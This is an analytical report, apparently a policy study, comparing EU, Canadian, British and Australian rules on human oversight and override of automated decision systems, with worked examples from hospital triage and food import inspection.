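Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists all five.

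Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice problems. For example, a nurse who knows that a hospital's triage system was trained mainly on adult patients will look more carefully at how it ranks a feverish baby. New problems are harder to notice. If an update makes the system rank chest pain lower, a nurse who sees a few such patients per shift probably won't spot the change, but a weekly count across all shifts would show it. Someone therefore has to monitor the totals as well as the individual cases.

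Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is modest, because a nurse can know about the bias and still accept a wrong ranking. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the clause, finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The point about context is strong. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has to assess and whether she must justify every departure from the ranking.

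The same analysis examines how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. A regulator can check that staff attended a course, but attendance is weak evidence of what they do on a night shift. A hospital could get better evidence by planting known mistakes in a training exercise and counting how many its staff catch.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 40 of them need immediate treatment. The system puts 100 patients in its top group, including 34 of those 40. The provider can truthfully advertise that the system finds 85 percent of urgent cases. A nurse might take this to mean that a patient in the top group has an 85 percent chance of being urgent, but the real chance is 34 percent. She also needs to know that six urgent patients are among the other 900, about one in 150. Providers should give overseers all three figures.

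Under Article 14, overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Reversal matters when the system has already acted, for instance by sending an ambulance to the wrong address. The article does not require overseers to give a reason. It requires the software to let a nurse change a ranking, but it does not give her the hospital's permission to do so. A provider could therefore meet its duty by putting a button on the screen, even if hospital policy forbids the nurse to press it.

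Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state". For a machine with moving parts, that usually means standing still. A safe state is less obvious for software that selects cases. If a food authority switched off its scoring system and released everything by default, every violation would reach the market. If it used random checks instead, it would catch only some of them. The provider and the authority need to agree on the fallback in advance.

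A system can comply with Article 14 of the AI Act without a human in the loop to approve each output. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The Act does not require a similar confirmation before a hospital moves a patient down the queue.

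### What the deployer must provide

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Eduverse's copy of the consolidated text, *Obligations of providers and deployers*, shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this sentence.

"Authority" is the most important of these words for override, but the article does not define it. At a minimum, an overseer should be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. Suppose a nurse may move a patient up the queue only with a consultant's approval, which takes 20 minutes. Her authority is then no use to a patient who needs treatment within ten minutes. A hospital could let her move patients up on her own and require approval only for moving them down, since a mistaken move down is usually more dangerous. But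 moving one patient up makes others wait longer, so the hospital should review how often she does it.

Any sensible reading of "support" includes time. If one person oversees 240 rankings in an eight-hour shift and does nothing else, she has two minutes for each. A hospital that expects her to read the notes and speak to the patient has to give her fewer cases or tell her which ones to examine.

Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. Two hospitals with the same software could therefore give their nurses quite different powers. That is reasonable, since a small clinic may have nobody senior on duty at night, but it makes "necessary authority" hard to enforce until regulators or courts set a minimum.

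Several of the deployer's other duties affect oversight:

- It must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the regulator and suspend use.
- If it is a public authority, it must not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.
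- If the system helps make decisions about people, it must tell them that they are subject to it.

The duty to suspend makes stopping a system compulsory, but this duty falls on the organisation. A nurse who suspects that the rankings have become dangerous therefore needs to know whom to tell, and that person needs the power to act that night.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That may be long enough for a hospital to investigate a death in the waiting room, but it would be too short for much of food safety. A shop can sell frozen berries more than a year after they cross the border, so an authority that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the record of the berries' score before anyone fell ill. Automatic logs may also leave out the reasons for an override, which the authority would then have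 to collect separately.

### When the duties begin

These duties will apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

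The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates apply regardless of when the standards appear, so another delay would need another law.

If a high-risk system is already in use when the duties begin, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public hospital that installs a triage system in November 2027 could thus use it for almost three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply. The hospital would also have a reason to put off a redesign that lets nurses question the system's rankings more easily, because the change might be significant enough to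 bring all the duties forward.

### Which systems the list covers

AI already helps European officials identify food safety risks and fraud, according to Claire Bury, a deputy director-general at the European Commission's health and food safety department. In remarks to journalists reported by the Romanian trade outlet G4Food, she also said that authorities can direct controls to where problems are most likely. Whether Articles 14 and 26 apply to such systems depends mainly on Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including essential services, law enforcement and border control.

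The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say the list is exhaustive. Resembling a listed use is therefore not enough to make a use high-risk, however much harm it could do. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

The list applies to typical uses in food safety and public health as follows. The "no" and "possibly" entries are inferences from the listed uses, because Annex III has no heading for food inspection.

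| Use of AI | Listed in Annex III? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking emergency patients or emergency calls | Yes | The list names both |
| Deciding who is eligible for a health screening programme | Yes | It controls a person's access to a public service |
| Scoring food businesses for inspection | No | No listed use covers routine food inspection |
| Selecting food consignments at the border | No | The border control uses concern people, not goods |
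| Detecting outbreaks | No | No listed use covers disease surveillance |
| Profiling individuals in a food fraud investigation | Possibly | The list covers profiling in criminal investigations |

Emergency triage is the clearest case. The European Commission's draft examples in *Essential Services* include systems that prioritise patients in emergency departments without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis. A system that diagnoses patients may instead be a medical device, to which the later date applies.

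The examples on screening show how a small change in purpose can determine whether a system is high-risk. A system that invites women for mammograms and also evaluates their eligibility is high-risk, but one that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, provided that nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude anyone. A health department could easily make the second system high-risk without changing the software. If the department has 5,000 appointments and the system identifies 8,000 people, someone will be tempted to use the output to choose among them.

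Outbreak detection is closer to the Commission's examples of disaster forecasting, such as software that monitors social media for a new topic or models how a wildfire might spread, which fall outside the high-risk category. But a system that recommends where to send firefighters is high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses covers the dispatch of emergency services. By analogy, software that reports an unusual number of *Salmonella* cases would fall outside the list unless it also used the data to dispatch ambulances. The Commission also treats linked AI systems as one when their joint output materially influences an individual decision. An outbreak model that feeds into the ranking of emergency patients could therefore become part of a high-risk system.

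Several listed uses apply only to evaluating natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. The Commission counts sole traders as natural persons, so the term includes a woman who runs a food stall in her own name but not a supermarket chain. The distinction does not affect routine hygiene inspections, which no listed use covers, but it could matter in a criminal investigation. The Dutch food authority, for example, has a criminal investigation branch. If such a unit profiled an individual trader suspected of selling horse meat as beef, the law enforcement part of the list might apply.

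An agency can't take a listed system out of the high-risk category by promising that a person will make the final decision. The Commission states that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, which determines its category. A provider can claim an exemption if, for instance, the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never if it profiles people. This approach is sound because otherwise a human signature could exempt the systems that most need oversight from the rules on how to oversee them.

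Some software may not count as AI under the Act, which defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce outputs. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A fixed rules engine like FDA's PREDICT might therefore fall outside the Act even if it performed a listed task. But the 2026 amendment includes expert and knowledge-based systems in its classification of AI for the bodies that certify high-risk products, so using rules does not by itself exempt software from the Act.

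One duty in the Act does apply to food inspectors' use of AI, because it covers every deployer. Originally, deployers had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", the knowledge they need to use AI sensibly. Since the amendment, deployers only have to take measures to help staff develop it. A food authority could comply by offering its inspectors a course and still deny them any power to reject a score. It may go further and write the five abilities into its contracts with suppliers.

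### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to software that processes personal data in most public and private settings, and has no list of uses like Annex III. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover some contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

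In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells that score to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

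The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

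Public health agencies could face the same problem. Suppose a company scores people who were near an infected patient, and a health department orders anyone above a threshold to stay at home. If officials follow the score in 99 of 100 cases without looking further, the score in effect determines who must isolate. The SCHUFA judgment concerned contracts rather than public orders, so this is an argument by analogy, but the gap in protection would be the same.

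The Court did not say what percentage of agreement with a model's recommendations is too high, and a percentage alone would be a poor test. If a model is right in 95 of 100 cases, an official who checks every case and makes no mistakes will still agree with it 95 times, only five fewer than an official who checks nothing.

A genuine human decision can take a case outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it doesn't change whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act. A hospital where a diligent nurse makes the triage decisions may therefore fall outside Article 22 and still have to meet every requirement of Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act.

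The GDPR protects living people and does not cover data about companies. If an authority closes two equally dirty restaurants because of their scores, the sole trader who owns one may be able to invoke Article 22, while the company that owns the other can't. The GDPR does cover any personal data in the company's file, such as the kitchen manager's name and training record, but to invoke Article 22 the manager would have to show that the closure significantly affected her personally. Since companies produce and import most of the food that authorities check, Article 22 will seldom help with an automated recommendation about food.

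### Powers and appeals in food control law

Companies are protected mainly by the 2017 Official Controls Regulation, the EU law on how authorities enforce food rules. It applies whether an authority selects its checks with a neural network or a paper list. Authorities must inspect businesses regularly and according to risk, taking into account each business's past record, the reliability of its own checks and any sign of a violation. They must also have enough qualified staff, train them and keep written records of the controls.

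Under the Regulation, an official veterinarian normally decides whether a consignment of animals or animal products from outside the EU may enter, although authorities can designate other trained staff for fish and some other products. Every such consignment also has its documents checked. Software can advise the veterinarian but has no legal power to admit the goods. This is a stronger guarantee than exists for the lower-risk lines that PREDICT clears in the United States.

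Officials who suspect a violation must investigate, and they detain the consignment until they have the result. If they confirm the violation, they can have the goods destroyed, sent back or treated. Inside the EU, they can order a recall or close a business. None of these powers depends on a risk score, so an inspector who finds rotten meat in a consignment rated low-risk can still act.

Businesses can appeal against these decisions under national law, and the right expressly covers companies as well as individuals. An appeal does not prevent the authority from acting promptly against a danger. A business can also obtain a second expert opinion on a sample at its own expense. The right of appeal does not cover the choice of whom to check, and neither do the appeals that Codex is considering. An importer whose fish spoils during a needless check would therefore have to seek another remedy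 under national law.

### A written power to choose another consignment

The clearest override power in EU food law is in a regulation on border checks, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2129*. The EU's information system for official controls randomly selects a consignment for physical checks. The authority may then accept that choice or "select a different consignment of the same category of goods and the same origin".

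The regulation also sets the minimum share of consignments that authorities must check physically. In the 2019 text, the rate is 100 percent for live animals, 30 percent for poultry meat, 15 percent for honey, 5 percent for gelatine and 1 percent for highly refined products. If 1,000 consignments of honey arrive from one country in a year, officials must check at least 150. If they reject 30 of the computer's choices, they must pick 30 other honey consignments from the same country, so the number of checks stays the same.

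This is a good model for an override rule. It lets officials use what they know, such as a damaged seal or a new shipper, but prevents them from using an override to reduce their workload. It also limits the harm from a bad override, since officials can only exchange one check for another of the same kind. Because the rates are minimums, they can check an additional consignment without dropping the one the computer picked. If they suspect a violation, they have to investigate anyway.

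A weakness of the rule is that officials don't have to give a reason for the exchange. The regulation aims to keep importers from predicting which consignments officials will check. An official who wanted to protect a friend's cargo could wait until the computer selected it and then choose another. Honest officials could also become predictable if they always picked the same few shippers. Both problems would be easier to detect if officials wrote a short reason for each exchange and a supervisor reviewed a sample.

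Overrides can also affect later checks. The rate of checks on a product from a given country goes up if its violation rate over the past 12 months exceeds the average for all non-EU countries by 30 percent. Suppose the average for honey is 4 percent. If the 30 percent is read as a relative increase, the trigger is 5.2 percent. A country with an average record would have about six violations in 150 random checks. If officials replace 30 of those checks with checks on consignments they distrust and find three more violations, the total is nine, or 6 percent. The rate of checks then rises from 15 to 30 percent for every honey exporter in that country, even though its honey is no worse than average.

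The extra violations are real, and the exchange was meant to find them, but the results should not be treated as a random sample. An authority can record whether the computer or an official chose each check, and use only the computer-chosen checks to compare countries. The regulation's rule for raising the rate does not distinguish between the two kinds of check.

The system in this case chooses at random, so an official who overrides it isn't contradicting an estimate of risk. A system that scores risk would also need a rule on what evidence justifies overriding the score. The basic design would still work, because an authority could let its inspectors replace any check the model recommends with another from the same risk group, as long as they record the reason.

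### The Council of Europe treaty and technical standards

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. It requires governments to adopt oversight measures suited to the context and risk, and to ensure that people can contest decisions that rely substantially on AI if the system significantly affects their human rights. It has no list of uses like Annex III, so a food inspection model can be covered without being listed.

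However, someone would first have to show that the model affects human rights, which is easier for a quarantine order than for a delayed container of honey. The treaty also lets each government decide how much authority an overseer should have. It takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and binds only those that have ratified it.

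Technical standards can be more specific than the law. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023, an organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and reviews its own performance. The standard's guidance on responsible use suggests having human reviewers with authority to override the system. A food authority can adopt the standard voluntarily and pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies. The certificate covers the authority's management process, so the system could still give an inspector a wrong score, or her supervisor could still never approve an override.

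An ISO certificate does not by itself show compliance with the AI Act. The European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards that translate the Act's requirements into technical detail. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. These standards were still overdue in July 2026, when the EU postponed the high-risk duties. If they don't arrive before December 2027, providers will have to work out for themselves what Article 14 requires of a triage screen, and hospitals will have to judge whether the result gives their nurses enough control.

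## What national governments require of their own agencies

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on a list of high-risk uses, which does not include food inspection. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when a federal department uses software to help make an administrative decision about a person or a business, whether or not the software counts as AI. A food importer can therefore benefit from the Canadian rules even if the EU's strictest duties would not apply to the same software.

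The United Kingdom's data protection law regulates significant decisions about individuals and covers companies as well as public bodies. Australia has a policy on how federal agencies use AI. The United States issued memorandum M-25-21 on "high-impact" AI in April 2025, but this comparison omits it because its terms on food safety, human oversight and waivers are unconfirmed. FDA does not consider PREDICT, its main import screening tool, to be AI, so a rule limited to AI might not cover it.

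| | Canada | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which uses are covered? | Federal decisions about people or businesses, with or without AI | Significant decisions about individuals | Federal agencies' use of AI |
| Who must decide? | A person, if the impact is high | A person or, with safeguards, software | Agencies promise a "human intermediary" |
| What training do officials get? | More as the impact rises | The legal definition sets none | General AI training |
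| Can the affected party obtain human review? | Through whatever appeal already exists | Yes, if software alone decided | The agencies' statements offer none |
| What must the agency record? | The system's decisions; a 2024 proposal adds overrides | The legal definition sets nothing | A register of AI uses |

### Which Canadian decisions count

Canada's directive took effect in 2019, and the government amended it on 24 June 2025 after a fourth review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The detailed wording discussed here predates that amendment. It comes from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which sets proposed amendments beside the 2023 wording. The government's current assessment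 tool cites some sections by different numbers, so the adopted text differs at least slightly from the proposal.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so it does not cover a city's restaurant inspectors. It applies to decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if the system only gives a score, a summary or a recommendation to an officer who makes the final decision.

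The directive seems to cover holding a container of food, because the delay affects the importer's interests. It less clearly covers choosing which container to inspect, but the guide's examples include launching an investigation into someone's conduct and using facial recognition to pick people for extra scrutiny. An outbreak alarm probably falls outside the directive as long as it concerns no particular company. If officials use the alarm to decide whether to recall one producer's spinach, it supports a decision about a client, and the directive should apply.

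The directive does not cover software that follows rules in legislation when applying them takes no judgement. For example, if a regulation required officials to test every shipment of a certain cheese, the directive would not cover a program that flagged the cheese, but it would if staff had written the same rule from experience. The distinction is sensible because the legislated rule has already been debated and published.

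The directive's exemption for older systems is harder to defend. The directive applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones only if the department has significantly modified them. Security patches don't count as significant modifications, and neither does retraining that leaves the model's capabilities largely unchanged. An import screening tool from 2015 could therefore keep flagging shipments for years without any assessment.

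### When a person must make the final decision

Each system the directive covers gets one of four impact levels. The table combines the score ranges in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* with the 2023 directive's rules on who decides and who approves the system. A deputy head is a department's most senior civil servant, and the Treasury Board is a cabinet committee.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Must a person make the final decision? | Who approves the system? |
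|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | No | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible, short-term | No | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | Yes | Deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible, perpetual | Yes | Treasury Board |

The 2024 proposal kept the dividing line for the final decision between Levels II and III. It also required a senior official to approve systems at Levels I and II.

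The score comes from a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15 percent from its risk score.

That deduction can remove the requirement for a human decision. Suppose a model for choosing which food shipments to hold scores 90 of 169 points for risk, or 53 percent. This puts it at Level III, so a person must decide. If the department also earns 60 of the 75 mitigation points, the risk score drops to 76.5, or 45 percent. The model is then at Level II and can hold shipments by itself. Any system with a risk score between 51 and about 59 percent can drop to Level II this way.

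Agencies earn mitigation points for measures such as audit trails and a process for challenging decisions. When a shipment is held for two days, these measures may protect the importer better than a hurried human sign-off would. But, like appeals against rejected food, they don't protect the people who eat a shipment that the model wrongly released.

The weighting also lowers the scores of food safety systems. Questions about impact are worth at most 52 points, and the single question about the type of decision is worth 8. A system with the maximum for both and zero elsewhere would score 60 of 169, or 36 percent, which would place it at Level II. Questions about data are worth 55 points, more than the questions about impact. They cover personal information, security classification and similar matters, which a model trained on company inspection records might largely avoid. Software that could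 release deadly food may therefore need fewer human decisions than software that handles sensitive files.

The government also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it can understate risk, because a department that has never checked whether its model treats small importers unfairly could get a lower risk score than one that checked and found a problem.

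Assigning one level to each system also doesn't suit food safety well, because a hold is easier to reverse than a release. An authority could let software order holds automatically but have an official approve the riskier releases. The levels don't prevent a department from being stricter than its score requires.

### What Canadian officials and importers get

At Levels III and IV, the 2023 text requires "specific human intervention points" and a final decision by a human. An official could arguably meet both requirements by clicking "approve" at the bottom of a long list. In 2024, the Government of Canada proposed better wording, under which people would review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override them. Under the proposal, software could still decide alone at Levels I and II, but people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override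 its decisions.

Training requirements increase with the level. In the 2023 text, staff need no training at Level I and documentation at Level II. They must complete courses at Level III. At Level IV, they must take recurring courses, and the department must be able to verify that they did. The proposal extended training to every level, fitted it to each employee's role, and added technical material and recurring courses at Levels III and IV. An inspector could learn from such a course that the model performs badly on new suppliers, but she would still need the details of a particular case to judge whether that weakness affects it.

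For systems at Level II and above, the proposal required the department to give importers an explanation of any denial of a service or regulatory action, including the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it. This is useful because the department can't explain how an officer used a score unless the officer recorded it. The department would then have recorded reasons for decisions that follow the software as well as those that depart from it.

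The directive does not create a new right to have a person reconsider the decision. The 2023 text requires departments to offer "any applicable recourse options", so an importer depends on the appeals that food law already provides. The proposal would also require departments to ensure that those options are timely, effective and easy to use.

The 2023 directive requires departments to document the system's decisions. The proposal added complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides to what departments must document, and required them to use these records to find and correct problems. The government's summary of the 2025 amendments mentions stronger testing and monitoring but not overrides. If the clause survived, it is one of the few national rules that treat an override as information about the software. For example, if ten inspectors independently release the same supplier's flagged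 shipments, they may have noticed that the supplier changed its factory, a change the model does not yet reflect.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in British law

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which became law in the United Kingdom on 19 June 2025, amends the UK GDPR. Section 80 defines a decision as solely automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The Act keeps the test in Article 22 of the EU's GDPR for whether a decision is significant.

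The word "meaningful" addresses an old ambiguity about how much human involvement counts. LOTI, a body that helps London councils use technology, notes in its report on automated decisions, *Humans in the lead* (2026), that the British GDPR's preamble describes "solely" as "without any human intervention". On that reading, a single click by an official might be enough to make a decision human. European data protection regulators' stricter guidelines did not count token involvement, and the new Act puts that view into law.

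The Act also makes it easier to automate decisions. Under the old rules, organisations could leave a significant decision to software only in limited circumstances. *UK data reforms unpacked*, an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the Act largely removes this restriction but keeps it for especially sensitive personal data. Health data are in that group. A health department that wants to use software to order people into isolation based on their test results would therefore still face the restriction, while a council that uses software to refuse a street trader's licence might not.

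When software alone makes a significant decision about someone, that person has safeguards, including human intervention and a way to contest the decision. These particular safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved from the start. This makes sense if someone properly considered a trader's application to a council the first time. But if the council mistakes a quick signature for meaningful involvement, the trader doesn't get a real human decision or the safeguards meant to make up for the lack of one.

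An officer who signs 40 refusals in an hour could hardly have read the applications, so her involvement doesn't look meaningful. An inspector who visits a kitchen because of a score and closes it because she finds rats there has plainly made her own decision. Most cases lie between these two. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reports evidence in its draft impact assessment that organisations' practice on meaningful involvement is inconsistent (ICO, 2026). The assessment accompanies draft guidance that the ICO published on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

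Ministers may also be able to determine when meaningful involvement has taken place, a power given to them in the Bill that became the Act. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, an opinion piece from before the law passed, warns that a government could use this power to relax the rules where a person can't practicably influence the technology. That worry is fair, since an overseer has the least control over those systems. A minister could equally use the power to set a useful minimum, for example that the official must have seen the file and been able to change the result without a supervisor's permission.

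The definition protects individuals, as the EU's GDPR does, so it gives no help to a company whose cargo waits at a port.

### The Science Council's advice on food

British food law has no comparable definition of human involvement. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* (2025), by the Science Council that advises the Food Standards Agency, considers whether that law needs new rules for AI. The council held a workshop in June 2025 where food businesses, regulators, auditors, academics and technology developers discussed four scenarios: safety checks on manufactured food, paperwork for certification, detection of disease in abattoirs, and document inspection at ports.

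The advisers, whose views are not necessarily the agency's, made six recommendations:

- Publish guidance for food businesses under which AI only supports decisions and people remain accountable.
- Monitor how food businesses use AI and what effects it has.
- Promote better data and common standards, without putting small businesses at a disadvantage.
- Support standards for testing AI, and a code of practice led by industry.
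- Work with other regulators at home and abroad.
- Commission research on how people in food businesses respond to AI.

The first recommendation rests on the principle that people should make all safety-critical decisions, which is too strict if taken literally. A dairy's pasteuriser, for example, automatically diverts milk that has not reached the right temperature, and it should not have to wait for a manager's approval. A better rule would let equipment stop food automatically but require a person to decide whether to release it. The person could then correct a false alarm at little risk to consumers.

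The report's practical suggestions are stronger. The FSA Science Council wants food businesses to name the people responsible for each safety process and make sure they are competent. It also calls for logs that record the software's output separately from the human decision. Such logs would help a business that relies on the due diligence defence in the Food Safety Act 1990, which lets it escape conviction by showing it took all reasonable precautions. They would be just as useful to an inspector who has to show why she released a shipment.

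For monitoring, the advisers suggest tracking how often people override or challenge a system. A drop in this rate can mean that the software has improved or that people are catching fewer of its errors. Suppose software is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and inspectors catch half of the errors and never override a correct recommendation. They then override 5 percent of its recommendations. A year later they override only 2 percent. If an update has cut the software's error rate to 4 percent and inspectors still catch half of the errors, 2 percent of all cases now end in a mistake. If the software is no better and inspectors catch only a fifth of its errors, 8 percent do. An agency can tell which has happened only by having someone recheck a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer.

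Workshop participants worried about the second possibility. In the abattoir scenario, they described "automation creep", in which inspectors gradually hand over too much responsibility and may lose skills. At ports, officials expected some colleagues to avoid tools they had not learned to trust, while other users might try to game them. These are informed predictions rather than measurements, which is a good reason to do the research in the sixth recommendation.

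However, that recommendation mentions only workers and directors in food businesses, although the discussion before it also covers inspectors. The recommendation on monitoring has a similar gap, because it concerns businesses' use of AI. The agency has its own AI tools, but none of the six recommendations specifies when its officials may override them.

The FSA Science Council concludes that food safety law needs no new rules for AI at present, as long as human accountability remains central. This is reasonable for food businesses, because the law already holds them responsible for what they sell, whatever software they use. But the evidence is limited, because most of the tools are still in pilots or trials. Some of the people who agreed that current law was sufficient represented businesses that new rules would bind, and the project's chair declared directorships in two companies that work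 with AI. The conclusion is weaker for inspectors, because holding an inspector accountable for a release does not give her the authority to refuse it.

### Australia's policy and two agencies' statements

Australia relies on agencies to organise their own AI oversight and publish a description of it. Version 2.0 of its policy on responsible use of AI in government requires them to name accountable officials, publish transparency statements, keep internal registers of AI uses, train staff and assess the impact of particular uses, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Artificial Intelligence transparency statement* (last modified February 2026).

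DAFF, the agriculture department, lists compliance and fraud detection among its uses of AI, but its statement excludes automation based on fixed rules. The statement would therefore not cover a rule that holds shipments from any supplier with two recent failures, though the importer would wait just as long as if a neural network had picked the shipment. Canada's directive would cover such a rule if staff had used their judgement to write it.

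The department sensibly makes its chief information and security officer accountable for compliance with the policy and has a different official promote the adoption of AI. This makes it somewhat less likely that the person who checks a system is also responsible for its success. This division of roles does not establish who at a port may release a shipment that software has flagged.

DAFF also promises that none of its AI interacts directly with the public "without a human intermediary or intervention". Under this wording, an intermediary could be an officer who examines the case independently or one who only relays a score from a screen. The statement does not offer importers a separate human review. DAFF encourages staff to take general AI training and requires them to accept responsibility for the accuracy of the output before they use outside generative tools. Staff also need enough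 time to check that output, but DAFF does not commit to providing it.

FSANZ, the body that sets food standards for Australia and New Zealand, described a much smaller role for AI in its February 2025 statement: improving customer service and office productivity. It reported that its use of AI had no impact on the public without a human intermediary. It was still considering how to monitor and evaluate its tools, and promised further controls if it expanded their use. Light rules are reasonable for office work, but the line between office work and safety assessment is not always clear. If a tool summarises 50 studies of a food additive and omits the one that found harm, a scientist who relies on the summary has no recommendation to reject. FSANZ could reduce this risk by requiring scientists to read the original studies before they use a summary in a safety assessment.

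### The parts of decision authority

An official has real authority over an automated recommendation only if she can use it during an ordinary working day. The requirements described above, together with guidance from data protection regulators, suggest six parts:

- She has the legal power to change the outcome, including by acting when the software recommends nothing. Canada's 2024 proposal gives people the power to override at every level.
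- She can see the reasons for the recommendation, including which data went into it. Canada goes furthest here, although its rules on explanations are mainly for the affected client.
- She has time to examine the case.
- She is competent to judge both the food or disease and the software. Canada requires training that depends on the system's impact, while Australia provides general courses.
- She has protection from reprisal when she makes a reasonable decision that turns out badly.
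- She can stop the system, or reach someone who can do so the same day.

Most of the rules cover legal power and competence in some form. They cover access to reasons less consistently, and most omit time, protection from reprisal and the power to stop.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. Overseers may lack time, training or independence and may fear the consequences of intervening, according to a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A later EDPS checklist (2026) asks organisations to define and document oversight clearly and to support it with training and technical safeguards. The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance addresses workload and genuine authority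 to override, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

A record-keeping rule can make the shortage of time worse. Suppose an inspector has 60 flagged shipments to review in an eight-hour shift, at six minutes each. The reviews take six hours, so if every override requires a 15-minute report, she has time for only eight. If the software is wrong about 12 shipments, she has to work late or let four mistakes stand. With a two-minute form, all 12 reports would take 24 minutes. An authority that wants records of overrides should therefore keep the form short, and should also ask for a brief reason when inspectors follow the software, so that agreeing isn't easier than overriding.

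The authority could protect inspectors from reprisal by adding one sentence to its procedures saying that supervisors judge an override on the evidence available at the time. If an inspector releases a flagged lot after a clean test and a customer later falls ill, her supervisor would ask whether she was right to trust the test. Without such a rule, she may learn to hold everything the software flags, since nobody is likely to discipline her for agreeing with it.

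The 2023 text of Canada's directive required plans for keeping services running if certain automated systems became unavailable. The 2024 proposal dropped that requirement, though other federal security rules may still call for such plans. A food authority needs such a plan either way, because a duty supervisor with no other way to choose shipments to inspect will probably leave a faulty model running. Letting her suspend the model for 24 hours and switch to random checks would give her a realistic alternative while someone finds the fault.

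## What happened when food inspectors could override the model

The Canadian, British and Australian rules don't show how inspectors use their power to override. The most direct evidence comes from an American city that in 2016 gave its inspectors lists of restaurants that software recommended inspecting, and recorded which ones they visited. The inspectors skipped most of the software's choices, and the restaurants they chose instead had fewer violations. FDA's import models affect far more food, but its published results don't include how often staff depart from the models' recommendations.

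### How FDA built and tested its import models

FDA first tested whether machine learning could identify seafood shipments that break the rules in 2019, and announced the pilot's third phase in August 2022 (FDA, 2022). The agency has since deployed several models, each for a particular hazard. FAO's 2025 review, by Van Meer and colleagues, describes the microbiology model in the most detail. FDA trained that model on more than ten years of import data, compliance records, and facts about the firms, such as how long each had been in business. The agency chose a method that lets staff see which facts raised or lowered a prediction.

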